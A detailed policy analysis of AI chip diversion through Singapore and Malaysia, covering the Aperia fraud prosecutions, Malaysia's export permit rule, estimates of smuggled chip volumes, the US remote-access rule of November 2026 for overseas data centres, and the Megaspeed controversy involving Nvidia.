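Most of the smugglers in the American cases allegedly routed chips to China through Southeast Asia, often through Singapore or Malaysia. Congress can regulate the American exporter, but once a server is in a Malaysian warehouse, finding it usually depends on local police or customs officers. Since early 2025, Singapore and Malaysia have both acted against diversion under their own laws.

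### Why chips take this route

Many multinational companies have regional offices in Singapore, where they can order and pay for servers that go directly from a factory to a data centre in another country. Other servers pass through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, often after a local firm has bought them from an American or Taiwanese server builder.

Malaysia has much more room for data centres than Singapore. Industry estimates put the country's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in November 2026, with about half serving the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers is largely lawful and separate from smuggling, but the industry's size helps smugglers because a Malaysian company ordering thousands of servers does not look unusual. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and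 does not make data centres disclose their end users.

Erich Grunewald of IAPS described the usual method to Transformer. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Because the import is legal, the paperwork for the first leg can be genuine.

Ordinary trade figures do not distinguish diverted AI chips from those bought for new data centres. Taiwan, where several of Nvidia's partners build servers, exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from about $400 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. New data centres, smuggling and a rush to buy before a planned US rule could each explain part of the increase.

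### Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue

Early suspicion of Singapore relied heavily on Nvidia's accounts. According to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*, Singapore provided 18 per cent of the company's revenue in the fiscal year it reported in February 2025, second only to the United States. The share was 22 per cent in one quarter. Singapore could not plausibly use that many chips, so some readers concluded that the excess was going to China.

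But these figures recorded where Nvidia sent its bills. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament on 18 February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. For its 2026 fiscal year, Nvidia instead sorted revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for 98 per cent. Singapore's share therefore fell from 18 per cent to at most 2 per cent, but the new method could have caused most of that drop even if the chips' routes had not changed.

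The minister's figure covers what Nvidia sold to customers in Singapore and delivered there, so it doesn't measure smuggling either. A server that Dell sold to a Singapore company would normally appear in Dell's sales, and Nvidia might have billed Dell for the chips outside Singapore. The servers in Singapore's main criminal case came from Dell and other server builders.

### The Singapore fraud case

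Singapore's police and customs officers arrested nine people on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three of them with fraud the next day. Court documents described in The Sun Malaysia's *Singapore charges 3 for fraud reportedly linked to Nvidia chips* list two of the three as Singaporeans and one as a Chinese national. The Singaporeans are Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the technology company Aperia International, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales. The Chinese national is Li Ming, who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

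The alleged lies were about who would use the servers. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Wei, Woon and Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro twice in November 2023 that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep the servers and rent them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

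Prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million (The Edge Malaysia, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions*, 2025). About US$250 million related to Wei and Woon and US$140 million to Li, according to Singapore Law Watch. Police have since barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which they allege Wei bought partly with S$38 million from the fraud.

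Singapore has been much more cautious than the press about where the servers went. K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said they had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but he did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. In the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he said the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and that this was "the highest I can put it". He declined to speculate about whether chips had reached DeepSeek. The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off that did not come from any government.

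The case has grown since then but has not gone to trial. Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026. In July they brought further fraud charges against all four defendants, along with money-laundering charges against Wei, Woon and Lim and a fraudulent-trading charge against Li. Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges, and their lawyers have asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026). On 13 November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies in which he held senior posts. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* reports that the two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, allegedly with reason to believe that the servers came from fraud. Their next court date is 4 January 2027.

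The 917 servers cost more than US$100 million in total, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If the total was close to that figure, each server cost about US$110,000 on average, well below the roughly US$280,000 that each H100 server cost in Lui's California order. Some of the Aperia servers may therefore have held fewer or weaker chips, or none subject to US export controls. The authorities have not claimed that every server contained Nvidia chips.

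Because the charges concern false statements to suppliers, prosecutors may be able to prove them without showing that anything reached China. Singapore still wants to find out whether anything did, and it asked the United States and Malaysia for information in March 2025. On 12 November 2026, its home affairs ministry complained that Super Micro had provided "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had brought little help, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. The Justice Department was itself investigating Super Micro employees for part of that time, which may explain its reluctance to share evidence.

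Location verification could have settled whether the servers went on to China, though not who was using them.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia at first played down its role. On 3 March 2025 its trade ministry said it was investigating, and days later the minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told parliament that no reports indicated a Malaysian link, according to Free Malaysia Today's *No reports to indicate M’sian link in Nvidia AI chip fraud case* (2025). By 24 March he was describing plans for tighter rules. The United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, Fortune (2025) reported.

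On 14 July 2025, Malaysia introduced a rule, effective immediately, that requires a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. According to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025), people must also notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that goods could be misused, even if the goods are not on Malaysia's list of controlled items.

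The trade ministry based its permit rule on a catch-all power in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this power as covering unlisted goods that someone knows or reasonably believes may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. A server bound for a commercial data centre in Shanghai doesn't obviously fit that description. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) says the government still admits that it has no specific laws against physical re-export. That admission is hard to reconcile with a permit rule that customs officers already enforce, unless the government doubts that the catch-all power would support a prosecution in every case.

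Customs officers have made at least two large seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. On 5 June 2026 they found 72 servers, worth RM52.9 million, declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. On 15 October they found another 30 with a similar false label. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) values the second shipment at about $12.2 million. Both shipments had been flown into the airport's free trade zone and were due to leave for another Asian country that customs would not name.

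Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that the authorities link five cases to the same syndicate, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The two large shipments alone come to RM102.4 million, so the other seizures were probably small. Officers caught both shipments by inspecting the cargo, and a permit system alone cannot stop a shipper who does not declare the chips.

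At least one important shipment reached China despite the permit requirement. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said on 30 November 2026 that a rack found in a Shanghai data centre had originally gone to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, months after the requirement began. The rack held 72 Blackwell chips. Gigabyte said it had obtained the necessary export permits and signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. It traced the rack by serial number, but only after the rack had turned up in China, in a facility linked to a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. This is probably the best example from the region for supporters of location verification, because an honest seller and a genuine permit did not prevent the diversion, and a working rack in Shanghai could not have passed a ping test from Malaysia.

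### Estimates of the chips reaching China

Criminal cases give only a minimum for the scale of diversion, and that minimum is uncertain because most of the allegations have not been proved. The best-known overall estimate, from the *Financial Times*, is that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in about three months of 2025. Researchers at CNAS, Epoch AI (a research institute that tracks AI computing power) and the China newsletter ChinaTalk have tried to estimate totals for longer periods.

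| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | April to July 2025 | Over $1 billion | None |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from cases and resale | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
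| Epoch AI, from trade data | 2024 and 2025 | Over $3 billion, via Malaysia only | None |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so newer chips count for more. By Epoch AI's figures, a B200 is worth about two and a half H100s.

A repost of the *Financial Times* investigation into the market inside China, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, describes open advertisements on Chinese social media and photographs of packaging with the logos of Supermicro, Dell and Asus. One seller accounted for nearly $400 million. The $1 billion total is based on black-market prices, which may be one and a half to two times what the manufacturers charge. It also covers the weeks when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went from Supermicro's customer to China, and nobody knows how far the two sums overlap.

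CNAS (2025) describes its estimate as a distribution of possible outcomes extrapolated from known cases, not a count. In simple terms, the model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which borrows the approach, uses ranges of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The highest sales figure is almost 60 times the lowest, so the range for the total is very wide.

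Epoch AI combines this resale model with a second calculation that starts from the suppliers. It lists alleged diversions worth about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and journalists have detected:

total smuggled = chips in known cases that reached China / share of smuggling detected

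If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China and investigators detected 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total smuggled would be under 190,000. At Epoch AI's middle estimate of 25 per cent, it would be 600,000, and at 10 per cent it would be 1.5 million. The detection rate is therefore the most important number in the calculation, but Epoch AI has no direct way to measure it and based its estimate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

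The number of chips in the known cases is also less certain than it looks. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine tenths of the 282,000 chips. Epoch AI's own model allows for the possibility that only half of the alleged Super Micro sales and none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, which would reduce the total to about 100,000. The Singapore entries appear to have been calculated from dollar amounts. They list 10,000 H100s for Aperia and 5,600 for Li Ming, exactly US$25,000 per chip in both cases, although Singapore has never published a chip count or named the chip model.

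Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the real total exceeds 300,000. That seems too confident, because the estimate depends heavily on two cases. Its central figure would amount to about a third of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS work, so the broad agreement among the three models is weaker support than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese importers have little reason to hide the servers because selling restricted chips is legal in China, whereas servers that leave Malaysia under a false label would not be counted in its server exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale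 smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different treatment of goods in transit, and not every server contains AI chips.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that follows illicit networks, searched six months of government records and concluded that the cases it found almost certainly understate the real volume. The combined evidence makes it very likely that at least tens of thousands of chips have been diverted, but claims that smuggling supplies a third or more of China's computing power are much less certain.

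### Changes in Washington and the region

The Singapore arrests came a little over two months before the Chip Security Act. Between the two, *DeepSeek Unmasked* cited the arrests and recommended location checks for high-risk destinations. But members of Congress were already worried about the route. Their January 2025 letter had asked for strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips*. The arrests probably did little more than give them a concrete example.

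The June 2026 House text's clause on regional differences fits the evidence from Southeast Asia better, because under it Commerce could require pings in Malaysia and accept audits in Germany. The sponsors have not publicly connected the clause to the Singapore or Malaysian cases, and exporters with low-risk customers had their own reasons to want it.

In Malaysia, the link between diversion and new rules is much clearer. The minister announced that rules would tighten after an American request, and the permit requirement came about a week after reports that Washington was considering limits on AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). Malaysia was also facing a 25 per cent US tariff and warnings about goods rerouted through its ports. An analyst quoted in Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*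 thought the ministry was trying to avoid becoming a target of chip controls. The cases exposed the problem, but the threat of losing access to chips and export markets seems to have contributed more to the rule.

Despite Malaysia's permit rule, the US included the country in tighter licensing rules introduced on 19 November 2026, along with Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. The Megaspeed scandal dominated the debate by then, so it is difficult to attribute the new rules to the older fraud case or the airport seizures.

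Singapore responded mainly by prosecuting. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that the country's laws were adequate and the issue was enforcement, though he did not rule out changes. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it expects companies to take them into account and will prosecute those that lie. It has also accepted American inspections, including a BIS check on Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further, saying the two governments were trying to arrange "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

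Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. Singapore's main complaint was that the United States had told it too little. These positions suggest that both governments could accept American monitoring if it gave their own investigators information, though neither Wong's remarks nor Malaysia's statements that month mention location checks built into chips.

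Sovereignty is a more sensitive subject in Malaysia's parliament. During a debate on the trade ministry's budget, the opposition member Wan Ahmad Fayhsal cited the alleged diversion and asked whether the country's trade agreement with the United States could force it to impose sanctions on China, its largest trading partner. One article of the agreement covers alignment on export controls, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. The government replied to such concerns that Malaysia would have to act only on matters of shared concern, but it has given its data-centre operators much less choice. Those using advanced chips must follow the BIS rules to get American supplies. A US tracking requirement could apply to them in the same way, as a condition of sale, without a new Malaysian law.

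## Chinese AI training on US chips in data centres abroad

Most business between Malaysia's data centres and China involves no smuggling. A Chinese developer can rent US chips in Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand, train a model on them over the internet and bring home only the finished model. Until November 2026, US rules appeared to allow this.

### Selling a chip and renting out its time

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, a company may need a licence to send listed hardware, software or technology to another country. A cloud customer receives only the results of a calculation. In January 2009, thirteen years before the first controls on AI chips, BIS said in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access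 To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In October 2023, BIS tightened its rules to require a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore no longer buy H100s without a licence, but a Malaysian-owned data centre could do so and rent them to the subsidiary. The rule covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company but did not specify whether renting counted.

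In such a deal, the developer signs a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, uploads its training data and code, and starts the run from an office in Beijing or Hangzhou. When the run ends, it downloads the model's weights as a file. Even the weights of DeepSeek's larger V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would fit on a portable hard drive, taking up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter.

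### How much training a rented cluster can do

The computing power used in a training run can be estimated by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

BIS measures a chip's power in total processing performance (TPP), which is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Dividing by 16, for the 16-bit numbers common in training, gives 2,250 trillion operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that top speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Assuming 40 per cent, a cluster of 5,000 B200s running for 100 days would perform:

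5,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta's Llama 3.1, a leading American model of 2024, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train. On H100s at the same utilisation, that is about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. In a little over three months, the rented cluster could do almost nine tenths of that training, or complete the main training run for DeepSeek's V3 about ten times. A frontier model in 2026 would presumably need more computation than Llama 3.1, so the cluster would have to be larger or run for longer to train one.

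Such a cluster would not stand out in Malaysia. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, it would draw 10 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of the country's estimated 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

### Evidence that Chinese developers train abroad

The rental market as a whole is much better documented than where any particular model was trained. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that as the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips, out of proportion to their economies. It attributes this to demand moving from China to neighbouring countries, where data centres could sell computing power back to Chinese customers. It also says that some of the chips were probably smuggled into China, so the import figures cannot show how many stayed to be rented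 out.

In November 2026 Nvidia told customers that operate data centres that at least 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. The requirement suggests that Chinese tenants already accounted for close to half of some operators' business, or more.

DeepSeek may have trained V4 abroad. Will DePue found traces of Blackwell chips in the model's weights, but they would look the same whether DeepSeek used smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia, as an unnamed US official suspected, or a rented cluster in Southeast Asia. Nobody has publicly confirmed either account.

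The US government hasn't cited a specific case to justify its new restrictions either. When it announced them, BIS (2026) said only that cloud computing had made it "increasingly possible" for users in restricted countries to use advanced American chips. That doesn't show how much of China's frontier training takes place abroad, since rented chips can also be used to run finished models, recommend products or do scientific work.

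### Why these chips pass a location check

Suppose the 5,000 B200s are in Johor, where their buyer said they would be. They would pass a ping test from Singapore and an on-site inspection, even if a Chinese developer were using every chip.

The test in the June 2026 House text of the Chip Security Act is whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. A rented chip stays in its data centre abroad, so more accurate location pings would not help. Offshore training is therefore a poor argument for the Act, even though its supporters and those who want to restrict rentals both aim to limit China's access to US computing power.

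To detect a restricted customer, the data centre has to find out who is renting the chips, who owns that customer and whether the customer is working for somebody else. It can start from contracts and invoices, but a Chinese developer could rent through a new company in Singapore with local directors.

Checking the workload would be even more intrusive. An operator can see how many chips a customer uses, how long they run and how much data passes between them. Thousands of closely connected chips running the same job for months are probably training a large model. But the operator might need to look at the customer's code or data to learn which model it is and who it is for, and most customers would regard those as trade secrets.

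### Warnings and guidance before the rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have limited how much computing power could go to most countries, and so how much their data centres could rent out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The same month, BIS issued a narrower warning that supplying chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese firms was a "red flag", a sign that the chips might serve a prohibited military-intelligence or weapons purpose. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a foreign company that did such training could also end up on the Entity List, which restricts its access to US goods. An exporter satisfied that the model was an ordinary commercial chatbot could still argue that the warning did not apply.

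BIS wanted firmer powers and supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through the cloud. The bill had some support in both parties but has not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The guidance of 31 May 2026 addressed a different gap, sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The October 2023 rule already covered companies with a Chinese ultimate parent, so the guidance seems mainly to have told exporters to apply that rule. The guidance made it harder for Chinese companies to own chips in Malaysia, but they could still rent them from a Malaysian owner.

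### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department released its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so companies have to comply while the public is still submitting comments. BIS described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an unusual way for an agency to announce its own rule, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

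Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

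| Hardware | Number that exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 758 chips |
| B200 | 334 chips |
| B300 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 5 racks |

The imaginary cluster in Johor has about 15 times as many B200s as the rule allows without a licence. A Chinese customer could rent 757 H100s without one, or about $26 million worth of servers at the price in Greg Lui's California order. On those H100s, DeepSeek's main training run for V3 would take about 147 days, and training Llama 3.1 would take more than four and a half years. The 147,000 GPU-hours that turned V3 into R1 would take eight days. The threshold is therefore a serious obstacle to training a large model from scratch but a minor one to improving an existing model.

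The threshold is also low compared with earlier policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. In 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which could hold thousands of chips.

BIS applies its regulations about moving goods to chip rentals by broadly interpreting "transfer (in-country)", a term for a change in the use or user of an item within a foreign country. If a data centre in Johor starts renting chips to a Chinese developer above the threshold, that change of use counts as a transfer and needs a licence, even though the chips don't move or change owner. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that took no part in importing them.

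The rule also covers indirect customers. According to its preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the restriction applies when a data centre serves an unrestricted company that is training a model for a Chinese one. This is aimed at the Singapore company with local directors. Chip suppliers must obtain enough information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, the supplier is presumed to know of the prohibited use and must clear up the doubt before shipping.

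Splitting a large order between several buildings does not avoid the threshold if the sites are "linked", meaning that they share resources and work as one. A developer might still rent 750 H100s from each of several unconnected companies. That would be useful for running finished models or for separate experiments, but much less so for one large training run, in which the chips constantly exchange data.

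An exception covers chips that only run commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. Whether the customer needs a licence depends on the workload, so the data centre would need a way to know that chips meant for recommending videos were not also training a language model.

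### A prohibition dating back to 2023?

In the preamble, BIS says that the 2023 rule on chips exported "for" a Chinese company always covered some rentals, namely those in which the Chinese company was the data centre's only customer or used more than half of its computing power. This claim surprised many lawyers. BIS adds that companies that had broken the requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

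This older test measures a customer's share of a data centre, while section 744.24 measures an absolute amount of computing power, so a rental can exceed one limit but not the other. A Chinese developer that rented all 500 H100s in a small data centre would use more than half of the site's capacity but stay below the 12 million TPP threshold. If it rented 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s at a very large site, it would exceed that threshold while using 1 per cent of the capacity. Nvidia's 51 per cent instruction resembles the older test, except that it apparently counted all of an operator's Chinese customers together.

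BIS has a reasonable argument from the wording, since "for" can mean "on behalf of". But in opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS told cloud companies that renting out capacity was not an export, and in May 2025 it warned that training for Chinese firms was a red flag without saying that some of it was already illegal. The lawyers at National Law Review describe the new reading as retroactive. An operator that followed the earlier advice would have a strong complaint if BIS penalised it for 2024 rentals.

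The new control's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate a service that a foreign company sells to a foreign customer, and notes that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers. In the rule's favour, it formally covers hardware that Congress has already allowed BIS to control. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's description of the control as "a logical extension of existing controls".

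### The AI Overwatch Act and Nvidia's change of position

Congress could settle the question of authority through the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three chip bills negotiators agreed to include in the defence bill. It includes provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in data centres abroad, which Senator David McCormick supports. Eastland describes the Commerce rule as the first step toward that goal. As of 4 December 2026, it was unclear whether Congress would adopt the 12 million TPP threshold, set a stricter limit or leave the details to Commerce.

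On 9 November, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, disclosed that the White House had added language on overseas data centres to the bill, according to The Korea Times. Commerce released its rule six days later. The Nvidia scandal was already in the news by then and may have sped up both steps. But it is unlikely to have led to the 132-page rule, which Legal 500 calls "long-awaited". BIS had also been asking Congress for the power to restrict remote access before the scandal broke.

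Nvidia's position changed more abruptly. The Information reported on 9 November that the company had been one of the strongest opponents in Washington of limits on Chinese firms' use of chips abroad. Three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide and encouraged Congress to write the rule into law. Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) reports that the announcement came days before Jensen Huang was due to testify to Congress. The rule already bound Nvidia, so the company gave up less by supporting it than it would have a month earlier. Compliance did not require Nvidia to ask for a statute, but a clear law might also suit it better than a rule that a court could overturn or BIS could reinterpret.

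### Objections from data centres and host countries

The most practical objection is that data centres don't have the information the rule requires. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle an operator to ask what its customers do for their own customers. Operators also need a reliable way to add up the computing power that restricted companies receive, and the rule doesn't make clear whether unrelated Chinese customers should be counted together. Three such customers each renting 300 H100s from the same site would exceed the threshold only if they were.

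Supporters can answer that operators know much more about their customers than BIS does, and that without the presumption of knowledge, an operator could plead ignorance and would have little incentive to investigate a profitable tenant. The threshold also spares most small customers. These arguments are persuasive when a developer rents thousands of chips under its own name, but less so when it hides behind several companies, because even an honest operator may be unable to trace the ownership.

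Operators could lose business quickly. A data centre that already provides a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and applying by that date is not enough. The rule does not define "significant". BIS decides case by case and has been losing staff, so some operators may have to cut off customers while their applications are pending. The losses could be large in Malaysia, where Chinese demand accounts for about half of capacity.

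The new licensing rules for Malaysia and four other countries apply even when the data centre has no Chinese customers. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. This could give American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, although they too must follow the limits on Chinese customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the Illinois server company International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He worried about "vilifying an entire region" but supported safeguards that would weed out bad actors.

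Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to report their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These figures would help show whether chips had gone missing, but not who was renting them. Malaysia has reason to cooperate, because the US Commerce Department has said it may take measures, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

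Host countries can also point out that the rule is less strict on American data centres. National Law Review's reading implies that a Chinese developer that lost its cluster in Johor could rent the same kind of chips in Virginia without breaching the rule, because it covers chips that have left the United States. US authorities could obtain records much more easily from an American operator than from a Malaysian one, but the developer could still download the finished model.

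## Megaspeed and the Nvidia leadership crisis of late 2026

Megaspeed International is a Singapore neocloud, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. It has data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers include Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials suspect that some of its chips went to China illegally, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* (Swan, Haberman and colleagues, New York Times, 29 October 2026) reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He resigned two weeks after the report and got his job back 11 days later. He testified to the Senate on 3 December, the day the three chip bills cleared their last known obstacle in the defence-bill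 negotiations.

### Megaspeed's purchases and the first inquiries

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, became its controlling shareholder in 2023. Megaspeed's assets then grew about ninetyfold, to almost $3 billion, by the end of 2024, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, as Chakraborty writes in The Indian Express.

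Trade records show that SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia chips and technology between June 2024 and February 2026. That would pay for roughly 17,000 H100 servers holding 137,000 chips, at the price of about $280,000 per server in Greg Lui's California order. Blackwell systems cost more, so the real number may be lower. Since 2023, US rules have required a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company. CNBC reported that Alibaba had secretly funded much of SpeedMatrix through shell companies, which, if true, would make it harder to argue that SpeedMatrix was buying only for itself.

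The Commerce Department began investigating in late 2024, after a department official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. The equipment might have been awaiting shipment elsewhere or installation. Jensen Huang later told senators that customers often left computers boxed for weeks or months.

In June 2025, the month BIS did its own check on Megaspeed, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put the company on a no-sale list. Huang testified that Megaspeed had obstructed some of Nvidia's inspections and that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". But SpeedMatrix, a Megaspeed affiliate, kept buying for at least another eight months, and Swan and colleagues found that Megaspeed's affiliates often bought through intermediaries. Either the ban did not cover SpeedMatrix, or the intermediaries got around it.

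In April 2026 the landlord of a Malaysian data centre ended Megaspeed's contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that could power about 34,000 chips. Megaspeed would have had to move any chips it had already installed there.

Singapore's inquiry, which began in February 2025, was about whether Megaspeed and other companies had made false declarations when they sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia. Police interviewed Alice Huang and took her passport on the day of the BIS check. In February 2026 they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations, and let her leave. The Straits Times reports that they also gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed and barred her from returning. The home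 affairs ministry, which announced these findings on 12 November, said it had not investigated her for espionage. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people other than Huang.

The US Commerce Department handed its investigation to the Justice Department in 2026. IBTimes UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'* (2026) describes the investigation as a criminal inquiry into possible export-control violations. The Justice Department is more cautious about the spying allegation than the anonymous officials are. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the department had not determined whether Alice Huang was a Chinese spy and that the FBI was investigating. China calls the allegation a smear.

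### Resignation, return and testimony

Swan and colleagues relied on unnamed people who knew of classified surveillance, so nobody outside the government could check their central claim. They reported that Trump had learned of the findings about a year earlier and chosen to do nothing. Current and former officials told them that some investigations and proposed sanctions involving China or Nvidia had stalled in the Commerce Department. When Trump first heard of the findings, officials did not believe Jensen Huang knew of any spying.

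Nvidia replied that his meetings with Alice Huang were normal customer business and that it had already investigated and disproved the smuggling claims against Megaspeed. It said Megaspeed was like any other regional customer. But Jensen Huang later said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list 16 months before this reply.

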